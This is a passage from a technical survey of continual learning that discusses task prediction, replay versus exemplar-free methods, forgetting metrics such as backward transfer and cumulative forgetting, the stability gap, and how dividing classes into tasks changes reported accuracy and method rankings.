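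### Within-task prediction and task prediction

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide class-incremental learning into two problems. Within-task prediction means choosing the right class when the task is known, which is task-incremental learning. Task prediction means identifying the task. For an image $x$, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is the product of the two:

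$$P(j,k\mid x)=P(j\mid k,x)\times P(k\mid x)$$

Suppose the image shows a 5. The model gives the pair 4 and 5 a probability of 0.60, and within that pair it gives 5 a probability of 0.95. The probability of 5 among all ten digits is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Telling the model the task replaces the 0.60 with 1, which raises the probability to 0.95. A perfect within-task prediction would instead raise it only to 0.60.

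Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the within-task loss and the task-prediction loss sum to the class-incremental loss. In this example, the within-task loss is 0.05 and the task-prediction loss is 0.51, about nine-tenths of the 0.56 total. In general, if the within-task loss is at most $\epsilon$ and the task-prediction loss is at most $\delta$, the class-incremental loss is at most $\epsilon+\delta$. Conversely, if the class-incremental loss is at most $\eta$, neither part exceeds $\eta$. Kim and colleagues conclude that doing well on both parts is necessary and sufficient for doing well at class-incremental learning. Their derivation assumes that no input belongs to two tasks.

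The product is exact for the probabilities of a single image, but only approximate for accuracy over a test set. If a model identifies the right task for 60% of images, and would choose the right class for 95% of them if told the task, choosing the task first and then the class gives an accuracy between 55% and 60%, depending on how often both errors occur on the same image.

Task prediction is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, the recognition that an input doesn't belong to any class a model was trained on. If each task has a detector that accepts only that task's images, the detector that accepts an image identifies its task. Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors give good task prediction, and vice versa.

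They tested this with HAT, which masks the weights that matter to earlier tasks, and SupSup, which finds a separate sub-network for each task. Both have almost no forgetting when told the task. They then replaced the ordinary training within each task with CSI, an out-of-distribution detection method that uses rotated copies of images as out-of-distribution examples. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

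| Method | Told the task | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% |

These figures isolate the value of the task identity better than the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, because HAT and SupSup train each task's outputs separately in both columns. Without the task identity, each method loses about 43 points, even though it forgets almost nothing. On Split MNIST, HAT falls from 99.9% to 81.9%, a much smaller drop than EWC's. The networks differed, but this suggests that much of EWC's drop comes from training that suppresses the old outputs.

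CSI raises accuracy by 5 to 8 points when the model is told the task and by more than 20 points when it isn't, so most of the benefit comes from better task prediction. Some of the gain may come from CSI's heavy use of altered images and combined predictions, which would help many methods.

Even with good detectors, accuracy can suffer if their scores are on different scales. In one test of nine methods, LwF had the best average detection score, but because its outputs favoured recent tasks, its accuracy was 45.26%, compared with 53.71% for the best replay method. Using a small memory of old images to rescale the outputs of HAT+CSI raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 51.7% on 200 classes split into five tasks. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that ordinary detectors are unsuitable regardless of scaling, because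 they ignore what the learner knows about the other tasks.

### Does class-incremental learning need replay?

In 2019 van de Ven and Tolias wrote that regularisation methods such as EWC fail in the class-incremental scenario and that replay "seems required". Replay may work because it lets a network compare old and new classes during training, but a model can also make this comparison at test time. By 2022 van de Ven and colleagues had widened the claim to include template-based classification as an alternative to replay. In this approach, the model keeps a description of each class and picks the class whose description best fits the input.

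Their generative classifier trains a small generative model on each class alone, estimates how probable a new image is under every model, and picks the class with the highest estimate. It never stores or replays old images, yet it scored 93.82% on Split MNIST and 46.83% on Split CIFAR-100. Both scores were above ER's, and the Split CIFAR-100 score was within 3 points of joint training. The method needs extra parameters, and classification is slow because each estimate uses 10,000 random samples.

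Khademi Nori and Kim prove that a generative classifier can match joint training in principle, because its loss contains no cross-task terms. The proof assumes that the model of every class is optimal, which can be far from true in practice. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the generative classifier reached 56.02% and joint training reached 82.07%.

HAT with CSI is further evidence that replay isn't necessary. It stores no images and uses no pretraining, yet it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.7% for the best replay method in the study, which kept 2,000 images. On the easier Split MNIST, it scored 94.4%, slightly below several replay methods.

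Recent exemplar-free methods mostly start from a large pretrained network and leave it frozen. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. For each class, TAP records the average of the image features and how they vary around it, then combines these statistics with CLIP's match between the image and the class name. On 100 types of aircraft split into ten tasks, it reached a final accuracy of 64.63%, against 63.43% for the best of three replay methods that used CLIP and stored 20 images per class. On a larger set of scenes, the scores were 81.67% and 77.09%. All runs used a single class order, so the small lead on aircraft could easily disappear with a different order.

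In the same paper, SimpleCIL, a 2025 method that keeps only the average feature of each class, scored 76.63% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and TAP scored 84.15%. Pretraining accounts for much of this accuracy, since CLIP scored 71.38% by matching images to class names, with no training on CIFAR-100.

Scores also have to be comparable between classes in TAP. It scored 71.15% on a set of 200 classes when it estimated each class's variation independently, and 81.27% when it blended each estimate with an average over all classes. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also pools information across tasks, using stored feature statistics to recalculate the classifier for every class seen so far. The boundaries of old classes can therefore change when new ones arrive, without the method using any old images.

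Replay is one way to compare classes from different tasks, and other methods now perform at least as well. These methods still need some record of the old classes, whether as statistics, generative models or separate sub-networks.

The claim that regularisation fails is also too broad. Khademi Nori and Kim propose that methods which only prevent forgetting can't exceed 100/T percent accuracy, where T is the number of tasks. Their own results are consistent with this limit, but they acknowledge a few published exceptions, and there are others. With ten tasks the limit is 10%, yet LwF scored 25.57% on Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison, and even fine-tuning scored 17.26% on Permuted MNIST. Kim and colleagues tested two exemplar-free methods that they class as regularisation, MUC and PASS, and both scored about 75% on Split MNIST, where the limit would be 20%.

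On Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, penalties on weight changes, such as EWC's, do little or no better than fine-tuning when training covers all the outputs and nothing else helps the model compare the tasks.

### Is task-incremental learning easy?

Results like these have led some researchers to dismiss the task-incremental scenario. Farquhar and Gal, for example, wanted experiments to stop supplying the task identity at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that the scenario looks easy because papers compare their methods with the wrong baseline. If the model always knows the task, it can use a separate network for each one and forget nothing.

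One experiment divided the usual number of parameters among the tasks. On Split MNIST, each pair of digits got its own network with 100 units per hidden layer, instead of sharing one network with 400. On Split CIFAR-100, the tasks shared frozen convolutional layers, but each had its own smaller layers above them. The separate networks scored 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100, higher than EWC and ER on both datasets.

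Only LwF and brain-inspired replay, which generates features of old classes instead of storing images, did better than separate networks. On Split MNIST their lead was at most 0.04 points, too small to mean anything. On Split CIFAR-100 they scored 78.59% and 79.14%, a clear improvement of about 2 points. To beat separate networks, a method has to use what it learned in one task to do better in another, and comparing it only with fine-tuning can't show whether it does.

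## How is forgetting calculated, and what can the number hide?

Measuring forgetting requires comparing accuracy at different points in training, so researchers test the network after each task and record the results in an accuracy matrix. The entry $a_{t,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$'s test images after the network has learned task $t$. In class-incremental learning, each test requires the network to choose among all the classes it has seen so far.

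Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | | | 95.0 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 90 | | 75.0 |
| After task 3 | 45 | 55 | 88 | 62.7 |

Each column shows accuracy on one task. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 95%, drops to 60% once the network has learned task 2, and ends at 45%. The final average accuracy is the average of the bottom row, 62.7%. Because the columns are tasks, dividing the same data into different tasks can change the forgetting score, as Korte and colleagues point out.

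### The standard scores

Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the row averages $A_t$ over all $T$ stages:

$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t, \qquad A_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}a_{t,j}$$

In the example it is 77.6%, about 15 points above the final average accuracy, because it includes the early stages when the network had few classes to choose from.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer, which compares each old task's final accuracy with its accuracy immediately after training:

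$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

Accuracy fell by 50 points on task 1 and 35 on task 2, so backward transfer, the average change, is −42.5. Task 3 is excluded because no training followed it. A positive score would mean that training on later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from each task's best earlier accuracy instead:

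$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T}a_{t,j}-a_{T,j}\right)$$

Forgetting in the example is 42.5 points, the same size as backward transfer, because accuracy on each old task peaked immediately after training on it. The two measures differ in a case given by Chaudhry and colleagues, where a task's accuracy goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%. Backward transfer measures a loss of 20 points, and forgetting a loss of 30. Forgetting is negative if a task's final accuracy is above its earlier best, as *CARES* (2026) notes. That paper gives accuracy in percent but forgetting as a fraction, so the units are worth checking.

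Chaudhry and colleagues also introduced intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. They train a reference network on the data of all tasks up to task $k$, measure its accuracy $a^*_k$ on task $k$, and subtract the incremental network's accuracy on the same task:

$$I_k=a^*_k-a_{k,k}$$

If the reference network scored 92% on task 3, intransigence in the example would be 4 points. Learning accuracy, the average of the diagonal entries $a_{j,j}$, is an alternative that doesn't require training a reference network. In the example it is 91.0%.

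These scores are connected. If $L_T$ is the learning accuracy, then

$$A_T=L_T+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

which for the example gives 91.0 − ⅔ × 42.5 = 62.7. Two networks with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different forgetting, if one of them learned more to begin with.

### Same name, different formula

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses "average accuracy" for the final average, which it notes other papers call "last accuracy". *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses "average accuracy" for the mean over all stages. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malware classification, averages backward transfer over every stage after a task, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use only the last stage. Masip and colleagues divide each task's later accuracy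 by its initial accuracy and subtract the result from one.

*Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Expansions in Vision Transformers for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) departs furthest from the usual formula. Its "average global forgetting" sums the drops in the row average between consecutive stages and divides by the number of tasks. The intermediate averages cancel, so only the first and last affect the result.

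Applied to the same example, these formulas give:

| Name used | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* | 62.7% |
| Average accuracy | *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* | 77.6% |
| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −42.5 points |
| Backward transfer | *FreeMOCA* | −40.0 points |
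| Forgetting | Chaudhry and colleagues | 42.5 points |
| Forgetting | Masip and colleagues | 45.8% of initial accuracy |
| Average global forgetting | *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Expansions in Vision Transformers for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* | 10.8 points |

The last figure leaves out the term for the stage before the first task, when average accuracy has no value.

### A network that learns nothing forgets nothing

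Suppose a network learns to separate 0 from 1 on Split MNIST, and someone then freezes all its weights. It keeps classifying zeros and ones correctly and gets every other digit wrong. A fine-tuned network does the reverse, classifying only the most recent pair correctly. If each network is perfect on the digits it still recognises, the scores are:

| | Frozen after 0 and 1 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
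| Final average accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Average incremental accuracy | 46% | 46% |
| Forgetting | 0 points | 100 points |
| Learning accuracy | 20% | 100% |

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, measured nearly this result for fine-tuning, with a final accuracy of 19.7% and forgetting of 99.6 points. Neither accuracy score distinguishes the two networks, and the frozen one gets a perfect forgetting score despite being useless. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) warns about the backward transfer metric for the same reason and adds a measure of accuracy during training.

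The same thing happens on harder data. Masana and colleagues trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and accuracy was 80.7% after the first. Freezing the networks then would have given a final average accuracy of about 8.1%, slightly better than the 7.9% that fine-tuning achieved.

Methods that restrict learning without stopping it can benefit in the same way. On class-incremental Split MNIST, Chaudhry and colleagues' version of EWC had forgetting of only 8 points but intransigence of 77 points on the last task. Since the reference network can't score above 100%, EWC classified at most 23% of the last pair correctly. iCaRL had the same final average accuracy, 55.8%, with forgetting of 19 points and intransigence of 46. (Van de Ven and colleagues' version of EWC scored only 20.64%.)

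On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues then let EWC store 25 old images per class. Final average accuracy rose from 23.1% to 33.6%, but forgetting also rose, from 3 to 27 points, so the more accurate version would look much worse if judged by forgetting alone. Intransigence fell from 17 points to −5, so EWC with stored images learned the last task slightly better than the reference network did.

More training can have the same effect. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an unprotected network on twenty tasks of rotated digits. With one pass over each task, its final accuracy was 53% and its backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, these were 43% and −40 points. The formula above implies that learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%, so most of the additional forgetting was of knowledge that the briefly trained network had never acquired.

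*Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2023) proposes measuring forgetting relative to what the network had learned, because the ordinary measure can favour networks that start with lower accuracy. For instance, a network that falls from 90% to 45% loses more points than one that falls from 60% to 30%, although both lose half their accuracy. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar "catastrophic forgetting rate". But relative forgetting still fails for the frozen network. It gives zero forgetting on the first task and is undefined on later tasks, where it divides by an initial accuracy of zero.

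### When the question gets harder

In class-incremental learning, the test of an old task changes as training adds classes. After the first task of Split MNIST, the network only has to classify an image of a 0 as a 0 or a 1. After the fifth, it has to classify the same image as one of ten digits. Accuracy on the first task can therefore fall even if the network still distinguishes 0s from 1s as well as before.

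Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, show this with a classifier that guesses at random among the classes seen so far. With five tasks of two classes each, it gets these scores:

| Task | Accuracy when the task is new | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 3 | 16.7% | 10% | 6.7 points |
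| 4 | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 points |

A classifier that guesses at random can have 16 points of average forgetting, although it never learned anything. Michel and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy and forgetting at each stage by the scores of a random guesser, which makes the stages of one run easier to compare. On a dataset of 200 classes in 100 tasks, the raw accuracy of experience replay fell throughout training, while its rescaled accuracy stopped rising at around task 65. This suggests that the network was no longer accumulating knowledge. But the rescaled and raw scores are equal after the last task, so the random guesser still ends with 16 points of forgetting.

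Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues change the test instead. To evaluate the first $k$ tasks, they use images of all the classes in those tasks and let the network choose only among those classes, however many it has learned since. They call the result cumulative accuracy:

$$b_{t,k}=\frac{1}{|D_{\le k}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\le k}}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y=\arg\max_{c\in C_{\le k}}f_c(x;\theta_t)\right]$$

Here $C_{\le k}$ is the set of classes in the first $k$ tasks, $D_{\le k}$ contains the images of those classes, $\theta_t$ is the network's weights after task $t$, and $f_c$ is its score for class $c$. The bracket counts one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Cumulative forgetting is then the average fall from the best value:

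$$F^{\Sigma}_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\left(\max_{i\le t}b_{i,k}-b_{t,k}\right)$$

Suppose a network has learned all ten digits and labels an image of a 0 as an 8. The ordinary measure counts this as an error. When $k=2$, the cumulative measure excludes the outputs for 4 to 9, so it counts the answer as correct if "0" has the highest of the four remaining scores. Unlike ordinary forgetting, cumulative forgetting can't be negative, because the formula takes the maximum over a set of stages that includes the current one.

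The researchers applied both measures to their CIFAR-100 replay network that compared all the classes seen so far, with its output layer retrained on balanced data after each task. Average forgetting, in points, was:

| Stored images per class | Ordinary, 10 tasks | Cumulative, 10 tasks | Ordinary, 20 tasks | Cumulative, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
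| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

With 20 stored images per class, the network could distinguish the classes of the first few tasks from one another almost as well at the end of training as at its best, but its final accuracy among all 100 classes was only 40.55%. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning and that researchers should stop using the ordinary forgetting measure in this setting. Masana and colleagues also found the measure less useful here, because classification gets harder as classes are added, which inflates measured forgetting. They used average accuracy as their main metric instead.

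The experiment supports the conclusion for replay with a balanced output layer. The conclusion is more doubtful for fine-tuning, because the cumulative measure leaves out every error in which the model assigns an old image to a class from a later task. Some of those errors occur because the model must choose among more classes. Others come from the suppression of old outputs, or from what Khademi Nori and Kim call task confusion.

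Joint training gives an idea of how much accuracy drops simply because the network has more classes to choose from. On Split MNIST, it reached 98.17% with all ten digits in van de Ven and colleagues' experiments, so the extra digits can account for less than 2 of the 99.6 points of forgetting that Hidekel and Raviv measured for fine-tuning. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, at very roughly 14 points. Masana and colleagues' networks scored 80.7% on the first ten classes, while Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' network reached 66.8% on all 100 when it kept every old image. The ordinary measure therefore overstates forgetting, and the cumulative measure can understate it.

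Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between 40.55% and 66.8% to knowledge that fails to transfer between tasks. A simpler explanation may be that the network with the small memory had to fit its output layer to 20 images per class, while the other had hundreds.

### Drops between the tests

All the scores so far come from tests run at the end of each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested in 2017 that researchers could add rows to the matrix by testing more often, but few did. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks falls sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers, a pattern they named the stability gap.

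De Lange and colleagues' clearest example is experience replay on 100 classes of photographs, split into twenty tasks. The usual tests gave a final average accuracy of 32.9% and forgetting of 32.3 points. They also recorded each old task's lowest accuracy at any point after the network had learned it, and these minima averaged 0.5%. The largest drop in an old task's accuracy within ten consecutive tests, one per training step, averaged 56.6 points.

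Testing less often misses part of the drop in accuracy. The average minimum accuracy was 1.4% with tests every 10 steps, 3.1% with tests every 100 steps and 3.6% with tests every 1,000. The 0.5% figure is an average of the tasks' minima, which may have occurred at different times, so it isn't necessarily the network's average accuracy at any one moment.

De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap in class-, task- and domain-incremental experiments, and with replay, EWC and LwF. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) shows that the gap can also occur when the network keeps all its old data, in tests on class-incremental versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a larger photograph dataset. The gap was largest at the switch from the first task to the second. The paper attributes part of it to optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps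 and overshoot when the task changes. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern of drop and recovery in agents that learn from rewards.

How much the drop matters depends on when people use the network. If they wait until training on a task is over, they never encounter it. But a system used during training could fail on nearly everything it had learned, and its published forgetting score would not reflect the failure. De Lange and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls the training data could trigger such a drop deliberately.

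### When accuracy reaches zero

Accuracy also can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that have learned classes 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Both misclassify an image of class 0. One gives class 0 a probability of 0.48 and class 1 a probability of 0.49. The other gives class 0 only 0.05 and class 2 a probability of 0.70.

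Anwar and colleagues propose six scores based on the network's probabilities. The confusion margin adds one to the probability of the correct class and subtracts the highest probability. It is 0.99 for the first network and 0.35 for the second. Other scores use the rank of the correct class. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, they found 31 cases in which a class had exactly 0% accuracy at some point in training. The middle half of the confusion margins in these cases ran from 0.32 to 0.50, so some classes were closer to a correct answer than others. They were still far from one, since the median rank score of 0.65 puts the correct class at about 36th out of 100.

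Anwar and colleagues also used recent trends in the scores to prioritize which old classes to replay. Using one of their rank scores raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 36.33% to 41.71% and cut forgetting from 53.20 to 44.52 points. Using the trend in the ordinary training loss worked about as well, with 41.44% accuracy and 43.73 points of forgetting. The experiment supports using a continuous measure, but the ordinary training loss may be enough.

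Averaging also hides how unevenly replay protects old classes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* reports that protection is uneven even when every class has the same number of stored images. An average over tasks could be the same whether the network forgot every class moderately or forgot half of them completely.

### Which scores papers report, and why rankings change

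Most papers report final average accuracy, average incremental accuracy or both, and some add forgetting or backward transfer. *CARES*, for example, reports final average accuracy and forgetting. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* uses the final average for some comparisons and the average over all stages for others, to match the papers it compares against.

The choice can change which method ranks first. Hidekel and Raviv compared LwF with their own method, spectral regularisation, which penalises changes in the parts of the network's output that new training is most likely to disturb. The last row of the table is estimated from the other two rows, assuming performance on each task peaked immediately after training on it.

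| | LwF, Split MNIST | Spectral, Split MNIST | LwF, Split CIFAR-10 | Spectral, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 80.3% | 77.9% | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Forgetting | 23.9 points | 11.3 points | 77.4 points | 51.6 points |
| Learning accuracy (estimated) | 99% | 87% | 91% | 73% |

On Split MNIST, LwF has the higher accuracy and spectral regularisation the lower forgetting. The accuracy lead is within the variation between runs, but the difference in forgetting is clear. Part of the reason is that spectral regularisation learned new tasks less well, so it had less to lose. On Split CIFAR-10, it came out ahead on both scores despite learning each new task much less well. (In the 2022 comparison, LwF scored only 21.89% on Split MNIST.)

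Final average accuracy and average incremental accuracy can disagree too, because the second gives early results so much weight. With ten tasks, the single test after the first task counts for a tenth of the score, as much as all ten tests after the last task combined. Suppose a second network in the invented example scores 75% after the first task, 70% and 68% after the second, and 66%, 63% and 66% after the third:

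| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Average incremental accuracy | 77.6% | 69.7% |
| Forgetting | 42.5 points | 7.0 points |

The second network is better at the end of training and forgets far less, but a paper that reported only average incremental accuracy would show it 8 points behind. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato printed their full accuracy matrices in an appendix, so readers can calculate all three scores.

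## How does the way classes are divided into tasks change forgetting?

Dividing the same 100 classes into tasks differently can change a method's final accuracy by more than 30 points and reverse the ranking of two methods. Forgetting can change too, but there is less direct evidence of this because most studies that compare divisions report only accuracy.

### Common ways to divide 100 classes

On CIFAR-100, most papers divide the classes equally, usually into ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five. Others begin with a large first task and add the remaining classes in small steps. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) calls a split with a large first task "warm start" and a split without one "cold start".

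Papers label these splits differently. Masana and colleagues write "(50/11)" for a first task of 50 classes followed by ten tasks of five, counting all eleven tasks. *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025) calls the same split "10 step", counting only the tasks after the first, but also uses "10 step" for ten equal tasks. Its 20-step warm start has 40 classes in the first task, followed by twenty tasks of three.

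| Split | Pairs of classes that share a task (of 4,950) | Weight of first task in final accuracy | Weight of first task in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks of 10 | 450 | 10% | 11% |
| Twenty tasks of 5 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 1,325 | 50% | 10% |
| 40 classes, then twenty tasks of 3 | 840 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 tasks of 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The last two columns differ for the large-first splits because the two scores weight tasks differently. Both groups weight final accuracy by the number of classes in each task, so a 50-class first task counts for half. The forgetting formula in *EFC++* weights every old task equally, so the same 50 classes count for a tenth. If accuracy on them fell by 40 points and no other old task changed, final accuracy would fall by 20 points, but forgetting would be 4 points.

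### Why a large first task favours frozen features

A network that has learned 50 varied classes has features that help it recognise other classes. Magistri and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, froze their features, and fitted a new output layer to all 100 classes. Accuracy fell much further short of joint training after 10 classes than after 50. Freezing the features therefore reduces accuracy less after a large first task, and it also protects that task's classes, which count for half of final accuracy.

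Masana and colleagues ran the same methods on both kinds of split, with 2,000 stored images in total and ten runs each. The table gives final accuracy in percent. LUCIR limits changes in the features, while IL2M corrects the bias in the outputs towards recent classes.

| Method, with stored images | Ten tasks of 10 | 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 11.3 | 39.8 |
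| Fine-tuning | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| EWC | 28.1 | 42.9 |
| LwF | 30.8 | 36.9 |
| iCaRL | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| LUCIR | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| IL2M | 41.8 | 41.0 |
| Joint training | 66.3 | 65.8 |

Joint training performs about the same on equal tasks and on the large-first split, so the full set of classes is no easier to learn with either. Moving from equal tasks to the large-first split raises frozen features by 28.5 points, enough to match fine-tuning, and takes EWC from almost 10 points behind fine-tuning to 4 points ahead. EWC beats simple replay on the large-first split but loses to it on equal tasks, so a paper that tested only one split would recommend whichever method did better on that split.

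The reversals are larger when methods can't store images. Magistri and colleagues tested exemplar-free methods over five runs, with the classes shuffled and the same training procedure for every method's first task. FeCAM freezes the features after the first task and records the mean and spread of each class. PASS keeps the features close to their old values and replays points drawn from around each class average. ABD keeps training the network, using synthetic images of old classes. EFC++, the paper's own method, restricts feature changes mainly in directions that matter to old classes. These are again final accuracies in percent:

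| Method | Ten tasks of 10 | Twenty tasks of 5 | 50, then ten tasks of 5 | 40, then twenty tasks of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 32.80 | 17.44 | 20.73 | 11.78 |
| PASS | 30.45 | 17.44 | 53.42 | 47.51 |
| FeCAM | 37.63 | 23.82 | 62.13 | 58.74 |
| ABD | 43.11 | 28.93 | 44.91 | 33.22 |
| EFC++ | 47.52 | 33.71 | 62.15 | 57.55 |

FeCAM trails ABD by 5 points when the classes are split into ten equal tasks, but leads it by 17 when the first task has 50 classes. LwF and PASS perform similarly on equal tasks, but PASS leads by almost 33 points when the first task is large.

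A large first task makes the benchmark harder for some methods. LwF loses 12 points, and EWC without stored images falls from 31.17% to 21.08%, although EWC with stored images improved in Masana and colleagues' tests. The drops are probably because neither method protects the first 50 classes well enough without stored images, and those classes now make up half the score.

High accuracy on a large-first split can also hide poor learning of the later classes. *PASS++* (2024) examined SSRE, a method with good average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100. On the final task, which had five classes, SSRE scored 44.32% and the paper's own method scored 78.80%.

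Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, tested whether features improve at all after a large first task. They split the 1,000 photograph classes of ImageNet-1K into a first task of 500 classes and five later tasks of 100 each. The existing methods could all store 20 images per old class. To test the features separately from the output layer, they took each network before and after the five later tasks, froze it, and retrained its output layer on all the data.

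Accuracy in this test changed by at most 1 point for LUCIR and four other methods. A reference network trained on all the data up to each stage improved from 60.4% to 70.8%. iCaRL and fine-tuning with stored images each lost about 8 points, so their features got worse. Among the incremental methods, only DER, which adds a new feature extractor for every task, improved substantially, from 60.0% to 66.9%.

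Kim and Han built a method that deliberately learns no new features. It freezes the network after the first 500 classes and trains only the output weights for each new group of classes, without any stored images. Its final accuracy was 60.5%, higher than every existing method they tested except DER, which reached 63.8%. The frozen features can't be forgotten, which helps the method score well on standard accuracy measures.

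The split only partly explains why AFC, one of the most stable methods, learned few new features. When Kim and Han used ten equal tasks of 100 classes, AFC's features still improved only from 42.1% to 48.8%, while the reference network's went from about 35% to 70.8%. AFC therefore learned few new features in both settings, but it ended 22 points below the reference with equal tasks and only 8 points below it with a large first task.

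According to *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, large first tasks are popular in exemplar-free research because they make limiting later learning less harmful. Some newer papers, such as *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025), report results both with and without a large first task, which makes it much easier to see whether a method depends on one.

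### What happens with fewer classes per task

Dividing the classes into smaller tasks of equal size usually lowers final accuracy. In the *EFC++* comparison, going from ten classes per task to five lowered the final accuracy of each of the five methods in the table by 13 to 15 points. With five classes per task, the network trains on twice as many tasks, and fewer than half as many pairs of classes appear in the same task.

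The way classes are divided into tasks can also change how methods rank. With 2,000 stored images and five tasks of 20 classes, Masana and colleagues measured accuracies of 40.9% for fine-tuning, 43.5% for iCaRL and 47.3% for LUCIR. With ten tasks of 10 classes, accuracy dropped by 3 points for fine-tuning, 10 for iCaRL and 11 for LUCIR, so both iCaRL and LUCIR ranked below fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning baseline also depends on the number of tasks. Without stored images, its final accuracy usually doesn't go much above 10% with ten equal tasks, 5% with twenty and 1% with a hundred. A method that scores 8% is therefore close to the baseline with ten tasks and well above it with a hundred.

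Masana and colleagues left out the extreme case of one class per task because several methods apply their training loss only to the current task's outputs, which doesn't work with a single class. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested a nearly identical case, with two classes in the first task and one in each later task.

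The paper compared several ways of adapting a large pretrained image network. Prompt-tuning methods leave most of the network unchanged and learn small additional inputs, called prompts, that change its features. The accuracy of most of these methods collapsed in this test. A simple classifier on the frozen features, which the paper calls RanDumb, scored 88.5% on a set of 200 bird species, close to the 91.1% from joint training.

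Prabhu and colleagues suggest that prompts learned from 20 or 50 classes have to separate many kinds of image, which makes them useful for later tasks too. Prompts learned from only two classes may separate those two and little else. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because they kept each method's original settings when they changed the task size. Unsuitable settings may therefore have caused part of the collapse. They also didn't run the same methods with intermediate task sizes, which would show whether performance declines gradually or fails suddenly.

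### One stream cut into 9-, 30- and 44-day tasks

Splitting an image dataset differently usually changes which images the network sees together. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of task boundaries by dividing one chronological stream at different points. Their experiment involves forecasting rather than classification, and no new classes arrive.

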